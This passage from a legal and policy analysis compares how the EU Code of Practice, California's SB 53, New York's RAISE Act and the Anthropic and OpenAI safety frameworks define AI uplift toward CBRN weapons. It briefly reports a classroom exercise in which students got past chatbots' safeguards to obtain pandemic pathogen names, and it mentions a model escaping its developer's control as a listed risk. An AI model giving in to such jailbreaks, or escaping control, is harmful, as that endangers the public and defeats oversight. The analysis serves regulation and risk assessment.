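The definition of systemic risk contains something like a baseline. According to the European Commission's Code, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which the Code's chairs describe as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. If much weaker models already guide a bookkeeper through a step as well as the newest model does, the newest model's provider can argue that this risk isn't specific to the frontier. The AI Act would then be closer to SB 1047, whose baseline included smaller chatbots, than to SB 53, whose exclusion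 leaves them out. The chairs wanted the Commission to make a similar position an enforcement priority, by making clear that it would apply the obligations only to risks specific to frontier capabilities.

### Barriers and impact in the Code of Practice

Providers that sign the Code have less use for this argument, at least at the start of an assessment, because CBRN is on the Code's short list of risks that every signatory must identify for its model. The European Commission's final text describes risks from enabling CBRN "attacks or accidents". After the word "including", it gives two ways a model could do this. One is "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", and the other is a significant increase in the impact that could result. Both apply to the design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use of weapons or materials.

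The barrier limb restores a person whom the recital had left out. "Malicious" describes intent rather than training, and it does not exclude governments. It would not cover a careless student who causes an accident with good intentions, but the opening reference to accidents does.

The impact limb does not refer to any kind of person, and it matters most for experts. Suppose a virologist already has a 90% chance of making a weapon that would kill ten people, and a model shows them how to make one that would kill a thousand, with the same chance of success. U(p) is zero, so the model has not lowered a barrier, but the expected number of deaths has risen from 9 to 900. The order would have covered this only through the general words around "such as by", whereas the Code covers it expressly.

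A signatory has to consider both limbs. The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a non-exhaustive set that is the minimum required, and its definitions also cover grammatical variations such as "includes". An assessment that considers only whether novices can now get started is therefore incomplete. The order's "such as by" is weaker because it introduces examples without obliging anyone to examine all of them.

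| Text | Whom the model helps | Weapons | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, section 3(k) | Non-experts, as an example | All four kinds | Substantially lowers the barrier |
| Executive order, section 4.2 | Non-state actors | Biological | Lowers the barrier |
| G7 code of conduct | Anyone, including non-state actors | All four kinds | Lowers barriers |
| Seoul statement | Non-state actors | Chemical and biological, with means of delivery | Meaningfully assists |
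| Recital 110 | Unspecified | All four kinds | Lowers barriers |
| Code of Practice, barrier limb | Malicious actors | All four kinds, and related materials | Significantly lowers barriers |
| Code of Practice, impact limb | Unspecified | All four kinds, and related materials | Significantly increases potential impact |

### How the Code leaves the choice of person to the developer

Anyone running a test must first specify who the "malicious actors" are. The Code leaves this to the developer, even though it contains a detailed profile of the attackers who might steal a model.

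The developer chooses early which attackers to consider. Measure 2.2 requires signatories to write "appropriate" scenarios in which each risk might materialise, and the developer decides how many to write and in how much detail. A CBRN scenario will usually need an attacker. Under Measure 3.3, the developer must build on those scenarios to model the risk, working out the steps by which the AI model could lead to harm. Under Measure 3.4, it estimates the probability and severity of the harm. An attacker left out of the scenarios is therefore unlikely to be included in the estimate.

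Measure 3.2 of the Code lists several testing methods, including question sets, red-teaming, simulations and human uplift studies, which compare people working with and without the model. The developer must use methods that suit the model and the risk, but the Code doesn't require an uplift study or specify who should take part in one. A study of either history graduates or biology undergraduates would count as one.

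Finally, Measure 4.1 requires the developer to set measurable "tiers" at which it will treat the risk differently. The tiers must be defined by what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. A developer can easily refer to people's expertise when defining them. One tier might be the ability to guide someone with no laboratory experience through a dangerous procedure, and another the ability to solve a problem that has defeated specialists.

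Two companies with identical AI models could follow the same sequence of scenario, model, test and tier and reach different decisions. One writes a scenario about a bookkeeper, recruits people without scientific training, finds that they achieve almost nothing with the AI model and judges the risk acceptable. The other writes a scenario about a virologist, has specialists work with the AI model, finds that it solves their hardest problem and adds safeguards before release.

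The Code limits this freedom. Its glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and a scenario about a bookkeeper is hardly enough to assess whether a model increases the potential impact of an attack. Developers should also consider the potential "number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors" as a source of risk. Novices might matter because there are so many of them, and experts because each can do more. The Code also mentions risks that a small number of actors can trigger, so the rarity of malicious virologists is not a good reason to leave them out.

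Appendix 3.2 requires evaluators to use state-of-the-art techniques, such as retraining the model or giving it tools, whichever attacker the scenario assumes. They must also draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the misuse actors in the scenario could. A developer therefore can't justify testing below the state of the art by assuming the attacker is a bookkeeper who knows nothing about AI, though assuming a more capable attacker can increase the effort required.

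A developer can also reduce its duties by comparing a new model with an earlier one. It may treat the new model as "similarly safe or safer" if the model has no materially different risk scenario, scores no higher than a safe reference model on relevant benchmarks apart from negligible differences, and shows no other sign of materially greater risk. The developer is then excused from commissioning independent external evaluations, among other duties. The result can still depend on which users the risk scenarios cover. If the reference model's scenarios featured only novices, a new model that was more useful to experts might still meet the first condition. The added risk would then have to be detected through the benchmark scores or the third condition.

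The main check comes from outside the company. The developer must send a report on the model to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models. Under Measure 7.3, the report must describe the results of the risk modelling, the tests and the developer's assumptions about how people will use the model. Measure 7.2 also requires a detailed justification for treating the risk as acceptable. An official can therefore see that the developer included a scenario with a bookkeeper but none with a virologist, and ask why. Independent testers will also have examined the model, unless the developer finds no qualified outside evaluators or relies on the "similarly safe" exception.

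All of this binds only providers that sign the Code, which is voluntary. A provider that does not sign must still assess and mitigate systemic risks under Article 55, and could defend a method that never uses the phrase "malicious actors". It would probably struggle to defend one that ignored skilled attackers, because Article 55 contains no exception for them.

The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations for newer models since August 2026. The Code requires signatories to interpret it in line with any AI Office guidance on the Act. The Office can therefore narrow the choice of attacker without amending either text, for example by requiring every CBRN assessment to include one scenario with a novice and one with a trained specialist.

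## SB 53 and the laws that copied it: deciding whether help is expert-level

SB 53 describes the help a model gives, whereas the executive order and the EU texts describe something becoming easier for someone. In AGORA's copy of the enacted law, a catastrophic risk involving a weapon requires an incident in which a frontier model is "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of that weapon.

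"Expert-level" describes the assistance that the model gives toward a weapon. The clause doesn't specify who receives the assistance, so the recipient could be a bookkeeper, a virologist or an army laboratory.

"Expert-level assistance" is grammatically ambiguous because English uses "-level" in more than one way. It can mean that graduates can follow something, as in "graduate-level textbook", or that something is as good as a graduate's work, as in "graduate-level work".

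### Three readings of the phrase

Assistance is expert-level on the quality reading if it is as good as an expert's, on the audience reading if only an expert could use it, and on the result reading if it lets a novice perform like an expert.

Write e for a competent expert and n for a novice. The quality reading compares the model with the expert as a source of help:

Q(M) ≥ Q(e).

The audience reading requires the model to help the expert and do next to nothing for the novice:

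U(e) > 0 and U(n) ≈ 0.

The result reading compares a novice who has the model with an expert who doesn't:

C(n, B + M) ≥ C(e, B).

Suppose the earlier page about dead cells is a step towards a weapon, and a panel of virologists judges it as good as anything they would have written themselves.

| Reading | What the page has to do | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Match what a competent virologist would have written | Yes |
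| Audience | Help the virologist and leave the others where they were | No, because the undergraduate gains 40 points |
| Result | Bring a less trained person up to the virologist's unaided 90% | No, because the undergraduate reaches 60% and the history graduate 10% |

The audience reading is the easiest to reject. Assistance is something a helper gives, like nursing care, and people who speak of professional-level care mean that the carer is good, not that only professionals can benefit. The audience reading would also have the perverse result that a developer could take a model outside the definition by making its explanations easier to follow.

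The result reading assumes a novice user, whom the clause doesn't mention. SB 53's drafters could have included one, since the executive order had referred to "non-experts" almost two years earlier. The result reading would also exclude all help to virologists, who already perform like experts. Its threshold is so high that even tripling an undergraduate's chance of success would not meet it, which is odd in a law about mass casualties.

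The argument for the result reading is based on the legislature's purpose. If the legislature was worried about amateurs, a court might interpret the phrase in light of that concern.

### How the phrase entered the bill

SB 53 began as a narrower bill that protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the 27 March 2025 version describes a "critical risk" that a developer's activities "will result in" more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or in damage above $1 billion. One route to that harm is "the creation and release of a CBRN weapon". The analysis does not mention a minimum quality of help.

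According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the 8 July version of SB 53 listed four "dangerous capabilities", including the capacity to "provide expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon. That wording was probably added that day. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) also records an amendment in the Senate on 23 May, but MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that the Senate passed the bill in May "under its previous language".

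Between March and July, the required link between the developer and the harm changed from "will result in" to "will materially contribute to", which is easier to satisfy. Requiring a minimum quality of help may have been meant to offset this, since almost any useful answer contributes something. This is an inference from the two versions, and the committee's analysis doesn't give it as a reason.

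The committee's stated reason is that each of the four capabilities is one that, "prior to the advent of frontier models, would have required expert-level knowledge". As an example, it contrasts a search engine, which can point someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a frontier model, which can put that information together and guide the user in making a new pathogen. The committee repeated the passage almost word for word in its September analysis.

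This is loose as a definition. The committee applied it to every item on the list, including a model's escape from its developer's control, which has little to do with what a human expert knows. But it does show that the committee took "expert-level" to describe knowledge, which the model supplies to a user who would otherwise have needed an expert.

Elsewhere in the July analysis, the committee was plainly concerned about amateurs. It warned that language models could, "at least in theory", enable "untrained malicious actors" to create deadly biological weapons. It cited a classroom exercise at MIT that tested whether chatbots could help people without specialist training. Within an hour, the students had got past the chatbots' safeguards and obtained the names of four potential pandemic pathogens.

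The state's expert report supports the same conclusion. Governor Newsom's working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) on 17 June, three weeks before the July amendments. It found growing evidence that foundation models contribute to CBRN risks "for novices", evidently meaning risks from novices who use the models. SB 53's co-sponsor Encode AI (2025) announced that the amendments drew on the working group's recommendations. After the bill passed, Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted the sentence about novices in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* as part of the case for signing the bill.

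A court would probably give that press release little weight, because it gives only one legislator's view and came out after the vote. The expert report is more closely tied to SB 53, because the legislature cited it in the bill's findings. Those findings mention "biological attacks" but not novices.

The drafters took ideas from the expert report, which used the word "novices", but wrote "expert-level assistance" instead. They may have wanted to cover more than novices. The same part of the report also records that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, which is evidence about the quality of a model's answers and doesn't involve novices. "Expert-level assistance" can cover both kinds of evidence, whereas "assistance to novices" would have left out the virology result.

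The phrase also had an established use by then. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2025) warned of faster access to "expert-level knowledge" that could "uplift" novices. It separately listed the danger that models would help "expert actors" develop novel threats. In that usage, "expert-level" describes what the model provides, not the recipient's skill.

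The quality reading therefore fits best. It adds no words to the text, and it still serves the committee's purpose, because an untrained attacker lacks help as good as an expert's. The committee's explanation also suggests a practical test of whether the user would otherwise have needed an expert to provide the same help.

By September the drafters had merged the list of dangerous capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk and changed "the capacity… to provide" to "providing". The definition now refers to an incident in which a model actually gives the help. A model whose safeguards reliably stop it from giving such help may therefore pose no catastrophic risk, even if it has the necessary knowledge. The executive order would still have covered that model, because the order's definition included models with technical safeguards.

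The September text also dropped the July version's reference to models that "assist in a cyberattack". A cyberattack now counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. Only the weapons clause of the definition still covers help to a person.

Critics of SB 53 mostly focused on parts of the bill other than the phrase "expert-level". The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed the bill unless amended, and the committee reprinted much of their letter. They objected to the revenue threshold, the penalties and the reporting deadlines, and they called the standard for whistleblowers "inherently subjective". In the reprinted passages they didn't object to "expert-level", though they could have made the same complaint about it. They may have accepted the phrase because it narrows the law. In July the committee defended the definition on similar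 grounds, saying it captured "only the most dire situations".

The phrase didn't come up at the final committee hearing on 11 September (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). When Assemblymember Diane Dixon asked for the worst scenario, Wiener began with "models that want to create nuclear, chemical, biological, radiological weapons". He was describing a model that makes weapons itself, while the clause is about a model that helps someone else make them.

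### Help that counts and help that may not

On the quality reading, expert-quality help can count even when the person receiving it is an expert. For example, a virologist who has been stuck on a problem for two years and gets the answer from a model has received help that a good colleague might have given.

Patient, elementary coaching is a hard case for a test of expert-level help. Suppose a model can answer questions only at the level of an introductory course, but will answer any number of them. Over a year, a bookkeeper asks it six hundred questions, such as how to hold a pipette, what a word means and why a dish has gone cloudy. Any competent second-year student could have answered them. If the answers enable the bookkeeper to make a weapon, the model has provided enormous uplift without giving one expert-level answer.

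A prosecutor could argue that the law refers to "assistance", not answers, and that a year of it should be judged as a whole. This is partly right, because knowing which of a dozen problems to tackle first, or noticing that a beginner has asked the wrong question, takes expert judgement even if every sentence is simple. But if the model only answered the bookkeeper's questions, and a student could have done the same, it is hard to call the help expert-level just because there was a lot of it. A drafter who wants to cover this case shouldn't rely on SB 53's wording.

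SB 53 also doesn't specify the field of expertise. A strict definition of "expert" narrows this law, although it widened the executive order's phrase. If only people who have made a biological weapon count as experts, a model's help would be expert-level only if it matched the advice of a handful of people, most of whom worked in secret state programmes.

| Who counts as an expert | Executive order: whose barrier matters | SB 53: how good the help must be |
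|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a science degree | People without a science degree | As good as a science graduate's |
| Specialists in the relevant field | Everyone outside that field | As good as a specialist's |
| People who have made such a weapon | Almost everyone | As good as a weapon-maker's |

The middle row makes the most sense for SB 53. Its clause covers help with creating or releasing a weapon, so the relevant field should be the one each step belongs to: virology for growing a virus, chemistry for making a nerve agent, and perhaps aerosol physics for spreading either. This also fits the committee's reference to "expert-level knowledge", because the committee was describing knowledge of pathogens and computer science and did not mention experience with weapons.

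On that reading, the phrase excludes few of the most capable models. In a result from spring 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, so it can presumably give help as good as a virologist's on at least some questions. The result doesn't show that the model could help with every step of making a weapon. Still, a developer has a weak argument if it claims that its frontier model falls outside the definition because the model is not yet "expert-level".

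"Expert-level" should also be read as a minimum that includes help no human expert could give. A strictly literal reading would exclude that help, and with it the most dangerous advice. The committee can't have meant to exclude it, because its own example, a previously unknown pathogen, goes beyond what most experts could offer.

The clause is also limited to help with the "creation or release" of a weapon. Help with releasing a finished weapon is enough, but the clause omits "acquire", which the executive order included. A model that helps a gang steal a finished weapon from a depot has not assisted in its creation, and the theft alone is not a release. Help with obtaining ingredients is different because that is part of creating the weapon.

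### What the rest of the definition adds

In addition to "expert-level" help, there must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on the model, or its release, will "materially contribute" to the required harm. Judging that contribution requires considering what the user could do without the model, which the phrase "expert-level" ignores.

Three people could each receive a page, as good as one a virologist would write, about a step towards making a weapon that could kill hundreds.

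| Recipient | Chance without the page | Chance with it | Expert-level? | Material contribution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virologist who already had the answer | 90% | 91% | Yes | Probably not |
| Virologist stuck for two years | 5% | 70% | Yes | Yes |
| Bookkeeper who can't follow the page | 0% | 0% | Yes | No |

The numbers are invented, and the law sets no threshold for "materially", but they show that applying SB 53 requires evidence about people after all. A panel of specialists can grade the page, but its grades don't measure whether the page helps anyone get further.

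"Contribute" is a weaker verb than SB 1047's "enabled". A developer might escape SB 1047's test by showing that the attacker would have succeeded anyway, but still face an argument under SB 53 that the model contributed by making the attack quicker or deadlier. The word "materially" would then have to separate serious contributions from slight ones.

The harm must also be large. The committee's amendments in July lowered the threshold from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50. If the foreseeable result of expert-level advice is a poisoning that kills ten people, the advice falls outside the definition. More than $1 billion in property damage also qualifies, which matters most for radiological weapons, because a device that contaminated a business district might hurt few people but cause that much damage. The public-information exclusion can still remove a risk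 that meets every other condition.

### Who fills in the meaning

SB 53 does not define "expert-level", and for most purposes the companies do. Under section 22757.12(a)(2), as reproduced by AGORA, a large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses "thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer chooses the thresholds and may use several tiers.

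A company can define its threshold in terms of what a novice could do with the model's help. For example, it might say it will add safeguards once its model can guide a person with a science degree through a dangerous procedure. The law allows this because a threshold is the company's way of identifying a catastrophic risk and doesn't have to repeat the statute's wording. But a company with only that threshold could overlook a model that is excellent for virologists but useless to beginners, which SB 53's definition covers.

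In that case, the company probably wouldn't be breaking the law. According to the committee's September analysis, the bill doesn't prescribe "any particular standards" for the disclosures. The penalty, at most $1 million per violation, is for things like failing to publish a required document, report an incident or comply with one's own framework. A company can set a narrow threshold in its framework and still comply with that framework.

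The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is a better basis for enforcement. A company that tested its model only on beginners and then announced that the model posed no catastrophic risk might have misled the public about how much the model could help experts. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. As long as "expert-level" has more than one reasonable reading, a company that picked the reading that suited it has a decent defence.

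The July version of the bill would have revealed more about how companies understood the phrase. Under amendments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed with Wiener, the first time a model crossed one of its developer's thresholds would have counted as a critical safety incident, and the developer would have had to report it to the Attorney General. The amendments also added independent audits from 2030. The committee argued that outside experts could test models against the published thresholds and check the developers' results. The final law kept the duty to publish thresholds but dropped the audits and the requirement to report crossings.

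A company can't rely on its own thresholds for one duty, reporting harm, because that duty uses the statutory definition directly. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises, normally within 15 days. Suppose police find that the bookkeeper killed 80 people after talking to a chatbot for a year. The developer must decide whether six hundred elementary answers together amount to expert-level assistance. With people dead and a deadline approaching, it would be unwise not to report because a second-year student could have given the same answers.

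California law doesn't expressly require any agency to keep the phrase "expert-level assistance" up to date. Section 22757.14 directs the Department of Technology to review recent developments by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and to recommend changes to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". That list doesn't include "catastrophic risk", the term whose definition contains "expert-level assistance". The Office of Emergency Services may adopt regulations that accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, but that power doesn't extend to the definition.

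This matters because the human benchmark may rise as specialists increasingly use AI themselves. If an expert's level means the level of a virologist using a frontier model, the standard rises each time the models improve, and a model could fall short of it while giving better help than any unaided person could. Comparing the model with an expert working without AI avoids this problem. The committee's explanation favours that comparison, since it refers to what was needed before frontier models existed. The legislature could have specified the comparison in a few words.

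### New York and Illinois

The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act set no standard for how good a model's help had to be. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* shows that this version took the term "critical harm" from SB 1047 and defined it as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model "caused or materially enabled". The harm could come through "the creation or use" of a CBRN weapon. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a developer couldn't deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

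The replacement came out of a negotiation over the whole bill. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed on a compromise that used much of California's wording and kept some of New York's provisions. Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

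New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains the new definition, including the term "catastrophic risk", the threshold of more than fifty people and the phrase "providing expert-level assistance". The phrase therefore came with the rest of the definition, so its inclusion is only weak evidence that New York's legislators preferred it to the words it replaced.

| Version | People killed or seriously injured | Link to the harm | Weapons wording |
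|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, March 2025 | More than 100 | Will result in | Creation and release |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | More than 100 | Will materially contribute to | Capacity to provide expert-level assistance |
| SB 53 as enacted | More than 50 | Will materially contribute to | Providing expert-level assistance |
| RAISE Act, original | 100 or more | Caused or materially enabled | Creation or use |
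| RAISE Act, amended | More than 50 | Will materially contribute to | Providing expert-level assistance |

The change narrowed New York's definition in one way and widened it in others. If elementary coaching from a model lets a bookkeeper kill 150 people, the original definition covered that because the model materially enabled the deaths, but the amended one may not, because the help may not be expert-level. If a model gives a virologist excellent advice and the attack kills 70, the original definition didn't cover that because the toll was below 100 (assuming the damage stayed under $1 billion), but the amended one can.

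Whether help is expert-level matters less than it did before the act was amended. Cooley notes that the amended act drops the ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk, so "expert-level assistance" now helps determine what a developer must describe and report, but not which models it must withhold. The reporting rules are stricter than California's. A developer must report most critical safety incidents within 72 hours, which is little time to assess a year of conversations.

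Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in 2026, and the Carnegie Endowment's report groups the state with New York. A law with a framework similar to California's may not use the same definition. New York's original RAISE Act, for example, also required developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but it had no expert-level test. A developer with a model on the market in Illinois should therefore check the weapons clause in SB 315 before reusing an assessment written for California.

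New York is better placed than California to settle what the phrase means. Cooley reports that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules under the amended act, and that California's law gives no similar power to the agency that administers it. The New York office could, for instance, require developers to compare a model with specialists who have no AI tools, or to judge a long conversation as a whole. Such a rule wouldn't bind a California court. But the two laws have nearly identical wording and cover most of the same companies, so a developer that followed one reading in New York would have some trouble defending a narrower one in California.

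## Deciding who counts as a novice and who as an expert

None of the statutes discussed here defines a novice or an expert, so the working definitions come from AI developers. Their published safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A weapons threshold usually describes a person and what that person could do with the model's help.

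### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and a higher threshold for new ones. In its system cards, which are reports on the testing of each new model, Anthropic calls these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. The wording below is from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still listed as current on the company's policy page on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

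A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain, and then deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The policy gives an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as an example. These people are assisted persons, like the executive order's non-experts, but they are a smaller group. It includes a physics graduate even when the weapon is a virus, but excludes a history graduate or a bookkeeper. The exclusion will seldom change whether a model reaches CB-1, because a model that can help a bookkeeper make or obtain a weapon can usually help a physics graduate do the same. It could matter if the model helps mainly by explaining elementary terms that the physics graduate already knows.

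A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to new weapons. With the model, a well-resourced team could design and deploy a weapon from start to finish, where otherwise it would have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic explains most of these terms in footnotes. The team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from top international programmes. The "small number" of specialists is something like hundreds. The weapon must be able to cause an event at least comparable to COVID-19, and "otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

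The higher threshold has changed a good deal since Anthropic introduced it. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the two thresholds, still contains the wording used just before version 3.3.

| Version | Whom the model helps | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programmes | Substantially increase their ability to develop CBRN weapons |
| Wording before 3.3 | Threat actors, such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | Significantly help them create or obtain, and deploy, weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 |
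| 3.3, May 2026, unchanged in 3.4 | A well-resourced team | Replace a world-leading specialist in making a weapon comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Version 3.3 moved the threshold away from an assisted person and towards a standard of help. Write g for the team, s for a specialist it might recruit and B for what it has without the model. The earlier wording asked whether the model helped the team significantly, so that

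C(g, B + M) − C(g, B) is large.

The current wording asks whether the model is as useful to the team as the specialist would be:

C(g, B + M) ≥ C(g + s, B).

Suppose the team has a 5% chance of success alone, 20% with the model and 50% with the specialist. The model quadruples the team's chances, which is surely significant help, but it falls well short of replacing the specialist. The same model could meet the threshold under the earlier wording but not under the current one.

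CB-2 only partly moves away from specifying who receives the help, because it still describes a team, while SB 53's phrase specifies no recipient. The team is there mostly to hold other things constant. It already has money and trained scientists but lacks a specialist's judgement, so an assessor has to compare the model's judgement with a specialist's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 follows this reasoning in concluding that the model's weaknesses limit its ability to substitute for scarce expertise. World-leading specialists are best placed to judge this, but there are few of them. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of another Claude model, agreed with Anthropic that the model probably fell short of CB-2 but warned that fewer than ten experts may have informed the finding.

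Anthropic wrote in the policy's changelog that version 3.3 "revises" the threshold to track the threat better, but called the change a clarification in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Two critics objected to calling it a clarification. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* calls the change a revision that makes the threshold harder to meet. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) calls the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass, because help of any other kind no longer counts.

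The critics are right about the amount of help, as the team with a 20% chance shows. Mowshowitz's point about the kind of help is even stronger. If a team's main obstacle is months of failed experiments, a model that prevents those failures could make an attack much more likely without replacing any world-leading specialist. "Strictly" goes too far, though, because the test now requires less damage than it did. A model that could stand in for a specialist in making a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 meets the current wording, but it wouldn't have met a test that required damage far beyond COVID-19.

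### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical"

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, also has two levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development.

For biological and chemical weapons, "High" in OpenAI's framework means that the model gives "novice" actors meaningful help that enables them to create known threats. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the definition of a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Anthropic's wording has no equivalent of "relevant". A physics graduate trying to grow a virus has a basic technical background, but a developer could argue that it isn't relevant. Neither company's framework uses "novice" or its equivalent to mean a member of the public.

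The "Critical" test refers to an expert. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code, applies the same test for its Tier 3. A model qualifies if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. It also qualifies if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. This second condition doesn't involve an assisted person, so it would apply even if the model were useless as an adviser.

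OpenAI's higher threshold therefore concerns experts whom the model helps, while Anthropic's concerns specialists whom the model replaces. Suppose a virologist is close to developing a dangerous new agent and finishes it with a suggestion from a model. If the agent is dangerous enough, the model meets OpenAI's test, because it has enabled an expert to develop a novel threat. But the virologist did most of the work, so the model hasn't replaced a world-leading specialist, as Anthropic's test requires. A model that met Anthropic's test by letting a few recent PhDs do without such a specialist would probably also meet OpenAI's test of enabling experts.

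The frameworks also assume different baselines. OpenAI compares the novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Anthropic's higher threshold uses the best AI models of 2023, and its lower one gives no date. With some invented numbers, suppose a new model gives a novice a 45% chance of completing a task:

| What the novice has otherwise | Chance without the new model | Uplift |
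|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 5% | 40 points |
| Best AI models of 2023 | 15% | 30 points |
| A rival's current model | 40% | 5 points |

A fixed date stops the uplift from shrinking each time a competitor releases something. Under SB 1047's exclusion, by contrast, smaller chatbots would have become part of the baseline as they improved. But a fixed date also makes the comparison harder to run. Someone who has used AI every day for three years can't easily go back to working as people did in 2021, and taking the chatbot away for an afternoon doesn't restore the habits that person would have had without it.

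### What the SB 53 frameworks do with "expert-level assistance"

SB 53 does not define "expert-level assistance", so one might expect companies to explain how they interpret the phrase in the frameworks they publish under the law.

OpenAI describes CBRN risk in the EU Code's language, as lower barriers for malicious actors or greater potential impact. It introduces these two possibilities with the executive order's looser phrase, "such as by", where the Code uses "including". It then sorts models into three tiers, and none of the tier descriptions uses SB 53's phrase.

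| Tier | What the model can do | Who receives the help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers minimal advantage over public information, "or provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts" | Experts, where the text names anyone |
| 2 | Enables the creation of known biological or chemical threats | Novices with a basic relevant background |
| 3 | Enables a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work itself | An expert, or nobody |

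OpenAI's Tier 2 comes closest to SB 53. One of its examples is information "similar to direct interactions with subject matter experts" that a non-specialist would struggle to find online or in manuals. If expert-level assistance means help as good as an expert's, this example nearly defines it. But Tier 2 also requires the help to enable a novice to create a threat. Expert-quality answers that no novice could use would therefore be good evidence under SB 53 but wouldn't be enough for Tier 2.

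The bigger mismatch is in Tier 1. In the earlier example, a virologist who has been stuck for two years on the way to a known weapon gets the answer from a model. On the best reading of SB 53, that is expert-level assistance, and if the weapon could kill hundreds, it may well be a material contribution. OpenAI's scheme treats it as a lower barrier for an expert, which belongs in Tier 1, the bottom tier. The word "minor" may not apply to the lowered barrier, since grammatically it goes with "uplift". Tier 1's examples also include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters, which is much more than a search engine provides.

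OpenAI could answer that a general-purpose model able to help a virologist who is stuck will almost always help science graduates enough to reach Tier 2. That is probably true of most frontier models, but it is still a prediction, and someone applying SB 53 should check it for the model in question.

A smaller gap is that OpenAI's tiers name only biological and chemical threats, although SB 53 covers all four kinds of weapon. The company says this is because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that it will keep researching nuclear and radiological risks. Another small gap is that its definition of severe harm mentions more than 50 fatalities, while the statute also counts serious injuries. However, OpenAI's definition begins with "including", so it doesn't rule injuries out.

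In a post shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic named its *Frontier Compliance Framework* as the document that meets the law's requirements. That framework covers all four kinds of weapon and has its own tiers. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* is separate and remains voluntary, and a footnote in it says that "catastrophic risk" has its plain meaning there, not SB 53's. CB-1 and CB-2 are therefore not Anthropic's interpretation of the statute, though a reader could easily mistake them for one.

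Results on the two thresholds don't show indirectly whether a model's help is expert-level under SB 53 either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports testing under both documents and concludes, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2. A model could reach CB-1 without giving expert-level help, because a great deal of patient, elementary coaching might be enough to help a science graduate make a known weapon. It could also give expert-level help and still fall short of CB-2, which compares it with one of the few hundred best specialists in the world, while SB 53's standard is more plausibly a competent specialist. A developer that reports "CB-1 but not CB-2" therefore still has to ask specialists whether the model's help is as good as theirs.

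One reason for the silence about "expert-level" may be that companies want a single document for two legal systems. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published a template for such a document, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on SB 53, and takes its description of CBRN risk from the Code. The Code covers risk assessment in far more detail, so it is the natural one to build on. But a company that follows the template has to add its own account of how good the model's help is, or its framework will leave out the one quality that SB 53's weapons clause mentions.

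### Six attributes an assessor has to fix

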